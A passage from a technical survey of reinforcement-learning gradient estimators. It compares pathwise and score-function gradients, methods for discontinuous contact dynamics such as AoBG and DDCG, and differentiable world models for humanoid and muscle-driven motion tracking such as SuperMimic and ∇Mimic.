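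The advantage in time was smaller than the advantage in steps because computing the gradients took about twice as long as running the simulation forwards. On the simple task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the model-free methods were competitive in training time, and PPO was ahead of SHAC at the start of training. Xu and colleagues had also made the tasks suitable for differentiation by writing every reward as a differentiable function and modelling contact with springs and a friction law without jumps. A simulator with hard contacts would have been a more difficult test.

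Two further experiments show what each part of SHAC contributes. Without the critic, SHAC couldn't learn a reasonable policy on any of the four main tasks, because training optimized only the rewards within the window. Ordinary backpropagation over windows of 64 or 128 steps got stuck on every task that involved contact. A four-legged robot trained that way ended up leaning forward and standing still.

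The other experiment varied the window on the four-legged robot from 4 to 128 steps, with the number of simulated steps per update held constant. Windows of 16 and 32 steps gave the best policies. With shorter windows, the policy relied too heavily on an inaccurate critic, and with longer windows, the objective became too rough to optimise. The best length will differ between tasks, since it depends on how fast differences grow and how accurate the critic is.

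### Does a model make value learning unnecessary?

A LessWrong discussion of this question began when tailcalled described a weakness of value functions in *tailcalled's shortform*, a collection of brief posts. An agent that has learned the values of many states may discover a new connection between two of them, such as a shortcut. Because value learning passes rewards backwards one step at a time, the discovery takes a long time to affect the values of all the states that lead to the shortcut. tailcalled proposed learning a distribution over the states the agent can expect to visit, weighted by their rewards, rather than a single number for each state.

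Another commenter replied that the real problem was the lack of a model. An agent with a model can work out the consequences of the shortcut without taking it again, by searching possible futures or by differentiating the model. tailcalled answered that this moves the problem into the model, citing DreamerV3, which trains its policy on rollouts in a learned world model and still learns a value function there. The commenter agreed that it was in some sense the same problem but thought it much easier to solve with an explicit model, because backpropagation carries information backwards so efficiently that one hardly has to think about it.

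tailcalled disagreed, on the grounds that longer rollouts cost more and become more chaotic, and that DreamerV3 therefore simulates only 16 steps at a time. The commenter considered these separate issues. Simulated steps are still far cheaper than steps taken by a real robot, and if the environment is hard to predict, other ways of planning will suffer too. tailcalled replied that the relevant comparison wasn't with a real robot. DreamerV3 uses its value function to estimate the reward after the end of the rollout, and simulating everything the value function covers would be impractical.

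SHAC's results support tailcalled on the main point. Its simulator was exact and differentiable, which is the most favourable case for backpropagation, but backpropagation still failed without a critic. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same reward at every step, the first 16 steps make up only 15 percent of the discounted return, and the first 32 steps only 28 percent, so the rest has to come from the critic's value function.

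As the commenter said, a model makes the remaining value learning much easier. Within the window, a single backward pass does what would otherwise take many updates, which probably accounts for much of SHAC's advantage over PPO. Training time is also a weaker argument against long rollouts than chaos is. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it grew only in proportion to the window, whereas a product of gains can grow exponentially. A value function isn't always necessary, either. Ma and colleagues trained policies over more than 100 steps without one by changing what the model takes as input, though on problems much simpler than a running humanoid.

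In the same discussion, tailcalled suggested that there could be systems whose exact derivatives blow up even though larger changes to the action have predictable effects. The function cos(ka) with a gentle slope added behaves this way. Its derivative at any point reflects the ripples, while a comparison between two distant points shows the slope. The score-function gradient makes this kind of comparison because it uses the rewards of actions that are some distance apart, which is also why it can handle sudden jumps.

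### Contacts and thresholds

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 if its action is positive and 0 otherwise, and samples the action from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. At μ = 0, half the actions earn the reward. Raising μ by 0.01 increases the share to about 50.4 percent, so the gradient of the average reward is about 0.399, the height of the normal curve at zero.

The slope of the reward is 0 at every nonzero action, so every pathwise sample is 0, and taking more samples doesn't help. The derivation in the previous section moved the derivative inside the average, which isn't allowed when the reward jumps. When μ increases, the average reward improves only because a few actions cross from negative to positive, and the slope at a fixed action doesn't include this effect. The score-function estimate averages 0.399, the correct value. With a baseline of 1/2, each sample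 of it equals half the action's distance from zero, and the variance is only 0.09.

Suh and colleagues use the same step function as their basic counterexample. They point out that the pathwise estimate is wrong and has zero variance, so an algorithm that rates an estimate by how much its samples scatter would rate this one as perfect.

Real physics arguably has no true jumps, and many simulators replace them with steep but continuous transitions. For example, the reward could be the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−a/T)), which rises from 0 to 1 around a = 0 over a width set by the temperature T. At T = 0.01 the curve is nearly a step, but it has a slope everywhere, so the pathwise gradient is unbiased again.

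About 90 percent of the gradient now comes from actions between −0.03 and 0.03, where the slope reaches 25. A standard normal action has a 2.4 percent chance of falling in this range, so all ten actions in a batch miss it about 78 percent of the time (0.976¹⁰). The estimates from those batches average 0.04, a tenth of the correct value. The other 22 percent of batches average about 1.7, more than four times the correct value. The estimator is unbiased, so the average over all batches is still 0.4, but most updates are far too small and a few are far too large.

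The small estimates also look precise. In half of all batches, none of the ten slopes is greater than about 0.02, so the measured variance is close to zero, although the actual variance of a single sample is 6.5. Inverse-variance weighting should give the pathwise estimate about 1 percent of the weight, but in a typical batch it gives more than 99 percent.

| Temperature | Steepest slope | True variance of one pathwise sample | Batches of ten that miss the region |
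|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 25 | 6.5 | 78% |
| 0.001 | 250 | 66 | 98% |

The region in the last column extends three times the temperature on either side of zero. As the curve gets steeper, the true variance rises but is less likely to be noticed. The variance of the score-function estimate stays at about 0.09 throughout.

Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. They define it by a very likely event, such as a sample missing the steep region, in which the estimates lie close together but far from the true gradient. Their simplest example is a random variable that equals 1/β with a small probability β and is otherwise 0. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 1/β − 1, yet for small β nearly every batch is all zeros.

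In the standard model of dry friction, the force on a sliding object abruptly reverses when the object changes direction. Simulators usually replace the reversal with a steep line across a small range of speeds. A narrower range gives more realistic behaviour, but Suh and colleagues showed that the variance of the pathwise gradient grows in inverse proportion to the width of the range. The shape of objects also causes jumps. A ball that just clears a rectangular wall keeps going, while one thrown slightly lower bounces back. Rounding off the wall with a dome replaces the jump with a very steep slope.

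Stiff contact can also cause trouble when a simulator models a collision with a spring, because the derivatives grow with the spring's stiffness. In one experiment, the learner had to find the forces that would make one block push another to a target over 200 steps. The pathwise gradient did better than the score-function gradient with a soft spring, but worse when the spring was a hundred times stiffer.

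Discontinuities can change which solution an optimiser finds as well as how fast it gets there. In Suh and colleagues' ball-throwing task, the pathwise gradient got stuck where small changes in the action didn't affect the distance thrown. In another task, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The best hits were close to the point where the ball misses the bar. The pathwise gradient pushed the aim past that point and couldn't recover. The score-function gradient settled at a safer aim because some of its noisy throws had missed and lowered the average. When an agent chooses between separate commands, every change of action is a discontinuous jump.

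### Mixing the two estimators

Most physical systems are smooth in some regions and discontinuous in others, so neither estimator is best everywhere. Inverse-variance weighting combines the two, but it can put almost all the weight on a wrong pathwise estimate, as in the sigmoid example.

Suh and colleagues therefore added a safeguard, in a method they call the alpha-order batched gradient (AoBG). It measures the distance B between the two estimates and calculates a margin of error ε for the score-function estimate. The user sets a tolerance γ for the error of the mixture. The method then chooses α, the weight of the pathwise estimate, to make the measured variance as low as possible while satisfying

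ε + αB ≤ γ

Suppose a batch gives a pathwise estimate of 0 and a score-function estimate of 0.4, so B is 0.4. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, α can be at most 0.25. The mixture is then at least 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, which is much closer to the true gradient of 0.399 than the result of inverse-variance weighting. If ε alone exceeds γ, the method uses only the score-function estimate.

In the pushing task, AoBG automatically relied on whichever estimator suited the spring. It also succeeded on two tasks where the pathwise gradient did badly. In one, a block had to drag another by friction, and the pathwise gradient made quick progress until the block slid off. In the other, a paddle had to bounce balls to a target, and the pathwise gradient produced a policy that missed many of them. AoBG's main benefit was avoiding these failures. It was slightly faster than the score-function gradient on both tasks,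 which is a modest gain for a method that needs derivatives from the simulator.

Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2026 and found AoBG difficult to use. Its margin of error comes from the score-function estimate, which is noisy. With small batches the margin becomes very wide, and the method discards the pathwise gradient when that gradient's low variance would help most. The tolerance γ also has no natural scale, and values that worked ranged from 0.005 on one task to 100 million on another.

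Their alternative, Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG), checks whether the slopes in a batch are consistent with the rewards. If the rewards vary a lot between nearby actions, the slopes must be large or vary a lot too, unless there is a jump that the slopes have missed. For actions with variance σ², the test is

variance of the slopes + margin ≥ 2(1 − c) × variance of the rewards / σ² − 2 × (average slope)²

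The constant c allows for functions that aren't exactly quadratic, and Onoda and colleagues set it to 0.3. The method uses inverse-variance weighting if the batch passes and only the score-function estimate if it fails.

The quadratic reward from the previous section, −(a − 3)² with μ = 0, shows where the formula comes from. Its slopes have mean 6 and variance 4, and its rewards have variance 38. With c = 0 and no margin, the right-hand side is 2 × 38 − 2 × 36 = 4, which equals the left-hand side. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side is negative, so the reward passes easily.

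For the step reward, the slopes and their variance are 0, while the rewards have a variance of 0.25. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.35, and the test fails. A typical batch from the steep sigmoid fails for the same reason. If one of the ten actions lands in the steep region, with a slope of 20, the average slope is 2 and the test passes. But the measured variance of the slopes is then 40, so inverse-variance weighting gives the pathwise estimate hardly any weight. The test is therefore needed only for batches in which the measured variance is misleading.

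DDCG matched or outperformed AoBG on the original tasks using a single value of c, and results were similar for any value between 0.1 and 0.9. On the ball-throwing task, DDCG still detected the discontinuity with batches of 10, while AoBG no longer used the pathwise gradient at all. This is partly because AoBG's statistic gets noisier as the number of dimensions grows. In a simple linear problem with 128 dimensions, AoBG's statistic needed about 65 times as many samples as DDCG's to reach the same relative precision. This comparison covers only the precision of the two tests, not how fast each method trains policies.

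### Is bias or variance the bigger problem?

These experiments used tasks designed to contain discontinuities. Onoda and colleagues also studied standard simulated robots and concluded that high variance is usually a bigger difficulty there than discontinuities.

They tested this with a method called IVW-H, which applies inverse-variance weighting separately to each time step and each component of the action. At every step, it measures the variance of each of the two estimators across the robots simulated in parallel and sets the weights accordingly. It combines the gradients with respect to the actions first, then propagates them to the policy's parameters. An action early in a rollout may have a pathwise gradient that is a long, unstable product, while an action near the end has a short and reliable one. A single weight for the whole policy gradient can't account for this difference. IVW-H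 needs no extra simulation, because the parallel robots already provide the samples.

The three tasks in the comparison were balancing a pole on a cart and controlling two robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. To make discontinuities a bigger problem, Onoda and colleagues made the ground contact 10 times stiffer for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper. The competing methods included GIPPO, an existing variant of PPO that reduces the influence of unreliable pathwise gradients.

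| Method | Pole on cart | Ant, stiffer contact | Hopper, stiffer contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function only | Worst | Poor | Better than pathwise only |
| Pathwise only | Good | Poor | Worse than score function only |
| Ordinary inverse-variance weighting | Good | Good | Good |
| AoBG | Good | Similar to ordinary weighting | Good |
| GIPPO | Good | Similar to ordinary weighting | Failed |
| IVW-H | Good | Best | Best |

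AoBG didn't beat ordinary inverse-variance weighting on Ant even after tuning, so its safeguard against bias didn't help there. With the original, softer contacts, GIPPO and ordinary weighting both worked reliably, and IVW-H matched or slightly beat ordinary weighting. Stiff springs caused variance rather than bias in the pushing task too, where AoBG and DDCG both ended up with weights close to those of inverse-variance weighting.

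The evidence for the general conclusion is still limited to three simulated robots, and the comparison didn't include DDCG, the better of the two detection methods. AoBG may have failed to help because its test is too noisy, not because there was nothing to detect. The result also comes from a particular kind of training, in which IVW-H used a critic that smooths the later part of the return, and the robots' contacts were stiff springs rather than true jumps. On the friction and paddle tasks, by contrast, inverse-variance weighting stalled without a test for discontinuities. A designer who sees training stall where contact begins still has reason to check for bias, but on robots like these it makes more sense to check variance first.

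### Learned models that smooth the dynamics

All of these remedies keep the true dynamics and change how the algorithm estimates the gradient. Another option is to differentiate a smoother approximation of the system. A neural network trained on data from a discontinuous system tends to round off the jumps, and this inaccuracy can be useful. If a network learns the step reward as a sigmoid with a temperature of 0.5, the learned reward has a slope of about 0.5 for every action near zero, and the pathwise gradient works again.

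Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *PWM*, which found that a world model can be easier to optimise than the true dynamics if it is well regularised, meaning that the network is constrained during training to favour smoother functions. They trained a world model on existing data, then used pathwise gradients to extract a policy from it in less than ten minutes per task. The method handled tasks with up to 152 action dimensions and outperformed methods that had access to the true dynamics. In a setting with 80 tasks, its rewards were up to 27 percent higher than those of existing methods, without planning while the agent was acting. These comparisons are between complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of smoothness from the effects of the data and other parts of the design.

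Ma and colleagues isolated the effect more directly in a task where an agent pushed a block towards a wall and was rewarded according to where the block ended up after bouncing back. The block's velocity reverses abruptly at the wall, but its final position changes smoothly with the strength of the push. Models that predicted the motion step by step made large errors at the bounce, which then compounded. The actions world model, which was smooth, never had to represent the bounce and predicted the final reward more accurately.

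That won't be true when the outcome itself has a jump. The sigmoid with a temperature of 0.5 predicts a reward of 0.45 for an action of −0.1, but the real reward is 0. The gradient still points the right way, but a policy that also has to save effort might stop just short of the threshold and earn nothing. For simulators with adjustable smoothness, Suh and colleagues suggest starting training with very smooth dynamics and gradually making them more realistic. A learned model usually has no such setting, so the designer has to test the finished policy in the real environment to find out whether the smoothing has harmed it.

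## Measured gains in continuous control

The best measurements of the pathwise gradient's benefit come from humanoid motion tracking, in which a policy controls a robot to copy recorded human movements. Engineers usually train such policies with PPO in a simulator. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one by differentiating a learned world model took less than a thousandth of the computing time.

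### How SuperMimic trains a policy

The robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Fifty times a second, the policy receives recent sensor readings and the next ten frames of the recorded human movement, and sets a target for each joint. The reward is highest when the positions, angles and speeds of the robot's body parts match the recording, and falls smoothly as they diverge. The policy therefore gets a reward at every step, and small improvements in the movement nearly always raise it.

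Training repeats three phases. In the first, the current policy controls 4,096 copies of the robot in MuJoCo Warp, a physics simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The program adds noise to the actions so that the data cover a wider range, and keeps the last 1,000 steps of each copy in a buffer.

The second phase trains the world model, a plain neural network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units. The program takes eight-step sequences from the buffer and gives the model the first recorded state and the recorded actions. From the second step on, the model works from its own previous prediction, and the loss sums the errors over all eight steps. This teaches the model to correct its own mistakes, and Liao and colleagues found that it stayed stable in rollouts far longer than eight steps.

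The third phase improves the policy while the model's weights stay fixed. It starts 4,096 rollouts from states in the buffer, and the policy acts inside the model for 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds of movement. The objective has the same form as SHAC's and includes a critic's estimate of the last state's value. The same rollouts provide the critic's training targets.

SuperMimic also removes one of the jumps that cause problems for the pathwise gradient. In the simulator, an episode ends abruptly once the robot strays too far from the recording. The world model instead predicts the probability that the episode ends, and the objective multiplies later rewards by the probability that it is still running, so a slight improvement in balance slightly raises the return.

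Liao and colleagues varied rollout length with and without the critic. Training without the critic failed at 16 steps or fewer. With the critic, 16-step rollouts did as well as 32-step rollouts without it, and 32-step rollouts reached the target return soonest. Going from 64 to 128 steps nearly tripled training time and lowered the final return. The best length is close to the one Xu and colleagues found for SHAC.

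The critic also improved recovery from pushes, which the return hardly measured. Liao and colleagues pushed the simulated robot while it held a pose with its arms out. The policy trained with a critic steadied itself within 2.4 seconds, even after the hardest pushes. The policy trained without one had a similar return in normal tracking, but it kept stumbling after the gentlest push, presumably because the reward for recovering often came after its 32-step rollouts ended.

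### The comparison with SONIC

SONIC is a motion tracker trained with PPO for seven days on 128 GPUs. Liao and colleagues compared its released policy with their own, SuperMimic, on 129,514 recorded motions. Within three hours of training on one GPU, SuperMimic exceeded SONIC's normalised return, the reward earned as a fraction of the maximum possible.

| | SONIC | SuperMimic, one GPU | SuperMimic, two GPUs |
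|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 168 hours | 3 hours | 9.8 hours |
| GPU-hours | about 21,000 | 3 | about 20 |
| Failed motions | 179 | 25 | 0 |

Both systems failed rarely, SONIC on 0.14 percent of the motions and SuperMimic, after three hours, on 0.02 percent. Most of the difference comes from a few difficult groups of motions. For example, SONIC failed all 44 flips and all 22 side rolls. Both systems had trained on these motions, so the counts don't measure how well either would copy a new one. A motion counted as failed if it met the condition that ended episodes in SuperMimic's training, and this choice may also have favoured SuperMimic.

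Training SONIC took about 7,200 times as many GPU-hours as training SuperMimic, and 56 times as much elapsed time. Some of that gap comes from hardware and data rather than the training method. SONIC ran on Nvidia L40 GPUs and SuperMimic on an H100, whose peak speed is between 0.74 and 5.5 times an L40's, depending on the kind of arithmetic. SONIC also trained on 611 hours of motion, compared with 265 for SuperMimic. Even if both differences counted in full, with the H100 5.5 times as fast, they would explain a factor of about 13 in GPU-hours, leaving a factor of more than 500.

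Other differences are harder to quantify. The comparison counts SONIC's whole training run, although SONIC may have reached the same return well before the seventh day. It also counts every GPU in the cluster equally, although extra GPUs can help PPO very little. Liao and colleagues say training was very stable across several random seeds and attribute this to the dense reward, but their figures don't show the variation.

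A smaller experiment controls for most of this. Liao and colleagues trained PPO themselves on LAFAN1, a set of 40 motion-capture clips totaling 2.45 hours. SuperMimic and PPO had the same motions, observations, rewards, network sizes and evaluation, but PPO had twice as many simulated robots per GPU. SuperMimic reached a return of 0.82 within 1.2 hours on one GPU. After 18 hours, PPO reached 0.60 on one GPU, 0.70 on four and 0.72 on eight. PPO used settings from an earlier tracking system, BeyondMimic, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. This experiment is still much stronger evidence for SuperMimic than the comparison with SONIC, although its headline ratio is smaller.

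### Where the gain comes from

Unlike PPO run in a simulator, SuperMimic computes its policy gradient by differentiation, runs its rollouts in a fast neural network, and reuses old data. Each of these differences could save time.

To isolate the gradient's effect, Liao and colleagues also trained PPO inside the world model, on the walking and running clips from LAFAN1, so that both methods had equally fast rollouts. SuperMimic matched PPO's best return with about 64 times fewer imagined steps. This is the study's cleanest measurement of the pathwise gradient's advantage, but it doesn't mean training was 64 times faster, because differentiating a rollout takes longer than running it forwards.

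The world model ran more than ten times faster than MuJoCo Warp at the batch sizes used in training, and 62 times faster with about 64,000 robots in parallel. A neural network takes the same time per step however many contacts the robot makes, whereas a simulator has to solve for the contact forces.

Nobody has measured the contribution of the third difference, data reuse. PPO discards its data after each round of updates because they came from an older policy, whereas SuperMimic can keep fitting its model on old data. We calculate from the published settings that each training cycle adds about 10,000 simulated steps and fits the model on about 164,000, so the model trains on the average step about 16 times before it leaves the buffer. PPO also passes over each batch several times (four in Deng's experiments), so the difference in reuse is smaller than 16-fold.

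These factors can't be multiplied to get a total. SuperMimic still has to run the simulator and fit the model, neither of which is measured in the 64-fold comparison with PPO's imagined rollouts, and faster rollouts shorten only the rollout part of training. When Liao and colleagues increased the training set from 1 to 264 hours of motion, the model's error over eight steps stayed between 0.007 and 0.011 on their normalised scale. All the motions involve the same body, so one model could serve them all, and the computing time needed to reach a given return grew slowly.

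### Learned derivatives and exact ones

The gain from differentiation need not require a learned model. *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) argues that SuperMimic is evidence for using derivatives, and that its world model is only an easy way to get well-behaved ones. Lu and Chen built a differentiable simulator for the same robot and trained on the simulator's exact derivatives.

The first attempt used SHAC, and every run stopped within minutes because a handful of extreme samples made the gradient explode. For example, when the robot's feet almost touch, the direction of the contact force between them becomes extremely sensitive to their positions, and its derivative grows as the inverse of the distance between the feet. In the update that stopped one run, a single sample out of 131,072 had a gradient 2.2 billion times the median. Scaling down the whole batch's gradient to a safe length doesn't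 help, because it shrinks the other samples' contributions to almost nothing.

∇Mimic limits each sample's gradient separately, relative to the median, at every step of the backward pass. It then moves each action a fixed distance along its gradient and trains the policy to reproduce the improved actions. This makes it possible to use the same compute-intensive simulated rollout for several updates.

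Lu and Chen also compared the exact and learned gradients at the same states and actions. For the typical sample, the two pointed about 25 degrees apart, which is close for vectors with many components. They disagreed most where the exact gradient was largest. In the top 0.1 percent of samples by exact gradient size, the learned gradient was usually less than half as long as the exact one, and in some samples it pointed the opposite way. The learned model therefore gives gradients similar to the simulator's on most samples and damps the extremes, which fits the earlier argument that smoothing can make a model easier to optimise.

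Updates on exact gradients were slower but more effective. ∇Mimic needed about 3,200 updates of 0.37 seconds each to reach a return of 0.82, while Lu and Chen estimate that SuperMimic needed about 41,000 updates of 0.1 seconds each. But the comparison doesn't settle which source of derivatives is better, because programmers soon made the learned-model method much faster. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that open implementations based on SuperMimic reached the same return in about three minutes.

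| Method on LAFAN1 | Rollouts run in | Gradient comes from | Hardware | Time to a return of 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Liao and colleagues) | Simulator | Score function | 1 to 8 H100s | Not reached in 18 hours |
| PPO (Lu and Chen) | Faster simulator | Score function | RTX PRO 6000 | Not reached in 6 hours |
| SHAC (Lu and Chen) | Faster simulator | Simulator | RTX PRO 6000 | Stopped within 4 minutes, at 0.37 |
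| SuperMimic | Learned model | Learned model | H100 | 1.2 hours |
| ∇Mimic | Faster simulator | Simulator, with extremes limited | RTX PRO 6000 | 20 minutes |
| Later versions of SuperMimic | Learned model | Learned model | RTX 4090 | About 3 minutes |

Both successful approaches differentiate the dynamics and limit extreme derivatives. However, the one that uses the exact simulator needed a program specialised for a single robot to compute the derivatives efficiently enough.

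### Designs that change one ingredient

*First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2025) describes DMO, a method that uses a simulator for the rollouts and a learned model for the gradients. At each step, the simulator computes the true next state, and the backward pass uses the learned model's derivatives at that state. Like Heess and colleagues' use of real trajectories, this avoids compounding prediction errors. It also lets the critic learn from accurate data.

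On simulated robots that included a humanoid and a dexterous hand, DMO converged in fewer than 4 million steps, less than a tenth as many as PPO. It also ended with better policies than PPO had after 160 million steps. But it saved at most 20 percent of the training time, because the simulator was fast and training and differentiating a model took time. DMO also needs new simulator rollouts for every policy update, so it doesn't benefit from a neural network's faster rollouts. Its policies also worked on a real four-legged robot, which walked normally and balanced on two legs.

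Robotic World Model (RWM), a 2025 system, makes the opposite change by running rollouts in a learned model but training the policy with PPO, so it never uses the model's derivatives with respect to the actions. Liao and colleagues note that policies trained this way have also worked on real robots. They tested the same basic design by running PPO inside SuperMimic's world model, where it needed 64 times as many imagined steps, which is an estimate of how much efficiency RWM's approach loses in that setting. However, PPO needs only usable predictions from the model.

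A third design uses a learned model for one part of the world and a simulator for the other. A racing drone flying through moving gates can only predict their motion from what it has observed, but its own flight follows known equations. *DiffDreamer* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the surroundings with a learned world model and computes the drone's flight with a differentiable simulator, giving both the same actions. It also splits the reward. The terms for smooth and accurate flight are differentiable, so their gradient passes through the simulator to the policy. Passing a gate is an all-or-nothing event, so a critic learns to estimate the return from it. The policy takes the predicted surroundings as input, but training doesn't differentiate through that input.

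Li and colleagues report that their method converges faster and reaches better final performance than model-free, model-based and differentiable-simulation methods in gate racing and in following a fast target. They also flew the policies on a real drone as a proof of concept. The tasks suit the division well because the drone's actions don't change how the gates move. A robot arm that pushes objects would also need derivatives through the objects' motion.

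Where a differentiable simulator exists, a designer can also use it to improve a learned model's derivatives. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Information Enhanced Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added the errors in the derivatives to the model's training loss:

loss = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖ + α [ ‖∂ŝ′/∂s − ∂s′/∂s‖ + ‖∂ŝ′/∂a − ∂s′/∂a‖ ]

Here ŝ′ is the predicted next state and α sets the weight given to matching the derivatives. Matching them addresses the problem of wrong derivatives that Jordan and Jacobs noticed. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the objectives for rollouts of different lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. At λ = 0 this is SVG(1), and at λ = 1 it is SVG(∞). They report better results than earlier methods on several robots, but the method needs a simulator that can supply the derivatives to copy.

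### From motors to muscles

He and colleagues tested whether SuperMimic's scheme also works for a body with hundreds of muscles. In their main model, a simulated human skeleton, the policy controlled 694 muscles. Each muscle has an activation between 0 and 1 that follows the policy's command with a delay. The equations for this delay are known, so He and colleagues wrote them into the world model and used a neural network to learn the rest of the dynamics.

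With SuperMimic's published settings, the policy reached a return of 0.83 on 108 new motions after 3.9 hours on one GPU. He et al. then cut the training time to 6.3 minutes. All times are averages over three seeds.

| Version, each including the changes above it | Time to a return of 0.83 |
|---|---|
| SuperMimic's published settings | 3.9 hours |
| Better optimiser, model structure and choice of starting states | 1.8 hours |
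| Faster program and simpler observations | 13.7 minutes |
| Exploration noise suited to muscles | 8.7 minutes |
| 50 decisions per second instead of 100 | 6.3 minutes |

Much of this 37-fold gain comes from software engineering, which left the amount learned per update almost unchanged. None of it comes from differentiability, because all five versions use the same kind of gradient. Comparisons of training time between methods, including those with PPO, can therefore depend heavily on how much work has gone into each program.

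The change to the noise addressed a problem specific to muscles. Ordinary random noise can push a nearly inactive muscle's command below 0, where the program cuts it off at 0. This removes much of the downward noise and raises the average, so muscles that should have been almost inactive received an average command of 0.050 instead of 0.0185. Noise from a distribution that stays between 0 and 1 avoids this without shifting the average.

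MuscleMimic, a tracker for a second body with 354 muscles, was trained with PPO for about three days. Policies that He and colleagues trained for 20 minutes failed less often than MuscleMimic on the same 108 motions and had smaller joint-angle errors, but their position errors were larger.

| 354-muscle body | PPO, about 3 days | World model, 20 minutes | World model, with actions refined |
|---|---|---|---|
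| Failed motions out of 108 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Joint-angle error | 5.9° | 5.5° | 5.0° |
| Body position error, relative to the pelvis | 25.0 mm | 28.0 mm | 23.6 mm |

In the last column, the program uses the world model again after training. Before each action, it takes five gradient steps on the action to increase the predicted return, much as Thrun, Möller and Linden improved plans in 1990. This also reduced the position error on the 694-muscle body by 26 percent, so the model contained information that the policy had not learned to use. The refinement is too slow to run in real time.

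He and colleagues tried two ways of training the policy to copy the refined actions, with one run each, and both made the policy worse. They suggest that a refined action contains both a real improvement and an error from the model's gradient, and that a policy trained on the error moves into situations the model predicts badly. In one run, the model's loss stayed above 0.25 instead of falling to 0.04, although that run's large update steps may also have contributed. Doubling the policy's learning rate early in training caused a similar problem and stalled half the runs.

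The policies also had trouble with longer motions. After an hour of training on clips of 1.5 to 5 minutes, the 694-muscle policy failed all seven test clips within 25 seconds. It copied the posture but drifted from the intended path, since its inputs didn't include its distance from that path, and differentiating the dynamics couldn't make up for the omission. Adding that input let the policy finish 2.5 clips on average, and refining its actions as well raised the average to 5.5.

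### Saving data and saving computing time

PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011, is the classic example of learning a model to save real-world data. It fits the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that works well with little data and gives an uncertainty with each prediction. PILCO carries this uncertainty through the rollout, so the expected cost accounts for it, and differentiates that cost with respect to the policy's parameters. It could learn tasks such as swinging up and balancing a pole from scratch in only a few trials. The method becomes slow with large datasets because the computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points.

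SuperMimic shows that differentiating a model can also save a lot of computing time. Lu and Chen estimate that it took 41,000 updates to reach its target on LAFAN1, which amounts to about 400 million simulated steps, or more than 2,000 hours of robot movement. That is practical only because a simulator provides the data, so the result doesn't show that a humanoid could learn this way from its own experience.

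### Where model-free training holds its own

People usually prefer PPO because parallel simulation is fast. When a simulated step takes almost no time, needing ten times fewer steps saves little, as DMO's modest time saving shows. On LAFAN1, however, PPO still hadn't reached 0.82 after six hours, even though Lu and Chen's simulator can produce 18.8 hours of robot movement per second. One likely reason is that a single policy had to control 29 joints across 40 varied clips, which makes score-function gradients noisier than they are for a simple gait. These runs also used BeyondMimic's PPO settings, so PPO might do better with other settings.

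Deng compared PPO with exact gradients on four much simpler tasks, using the same networks for both. Training with exact gradients took between 1.07 and 4.3 times fewer simulated steps to reach a target return, and between 3.9 and 15.9 times fewer updates. On three of the tasks, PPO's average final return was still below the target, so those ratios may partly reflect how long each run lasted. On the fourth, moving a point along a line, exact gradients needed 1.8 times fewer steps and 6.7 times fewer updates, but PPO also solved the task, so the practical benefit was small.

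Sparse rewards are a more basic difficulty, since a policy that has never earned a reward may have no gradient to follow. When Amigo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to rise onto its front legs, two of DMO's three versions did badly because they explored too little. The third succeeded with several changes, including a bonus for varied actions. This shows that a good gradient doesn't replace exploration. It isn't evidence that PPO would have done better, since PPO also has to find a reward before it can learn from it.

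Model-free training also keeps an advantage where the dynamics are hard to learn. SuperMimic left random pushes out of its training because its world model could not represent the sudden changes in speed, and it trained only on flat ground, without objects to handle. PPO can train on any event the simulator can produce. He and colleagues cite TERRA, a 2026 system that used PPO to train a muscle-driven body on 9.4 hours of movement over reconstructed terrain, in about 20 hours on four GPUs. Nobody has yet trained a differentiable world model on the same task, so it isn't clear whether one would fail or just take more work.

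The evidence for differentiating a model is therefore strongest for complex bodies with continuous actions, where the reward is informative at every step, rollouts are short and end with a critic's value estimate, and one dynamics model can be reused for many motions. In these cases, a learned model is worth using despite its errors if it runs much faster than the simulator or if the simulator can't provide usable derivatives. For a simple task with a fast simulator, PPO takes little extra time and avoids the work of building and checking a model.

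## Why discrete actions break the gradient

In the ball-throwing task, the outcome jumps when the ball hits the wall, but the action is continuous, so the learner can try a throw at 40.5 degrees as well as at 40 or 41. An agent that chooses between the discrete commands "copy" and "delete" can't run a command that is 90 percent copy and 10 percent delete, so no experiment can measure the effect of changing the command slightly. Smoother contacts or more samples near the wall don't help here. However, the policy's probabilities still vary smoothly with its weights, and all the methods below rely on that.

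### Listing every action

If there are only a few actions, the algorithm can list them all. With Q(a) for the value of action a, the expected return is a probability-weighted sum:

J(θ) = Σₐ p(a; θ) Q(a)

The probabilities are differentiable and the values are just numbers, so the gradient is exact for those values. It needs no sampling and no slope of Q. A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The derivative of J with respect to the logit of action i is then

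pᵢ (Qᵢ − J)

Discrete actions do not by themselves prevent training by gradient. Suppose an agent presses one of three buttons with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the buttons' values are 2, 5 and 8. The expected return is 4.1, and its derivatives with respect to the softmax logits are −1.05, 0.27 and 0.78, so a gradient step makes the first button less likely and the other two more likely. The score-function estimator gives the same gradient on average, but with noise. To get the values, the designer can run a world model once per button or train a critic with one output per button.

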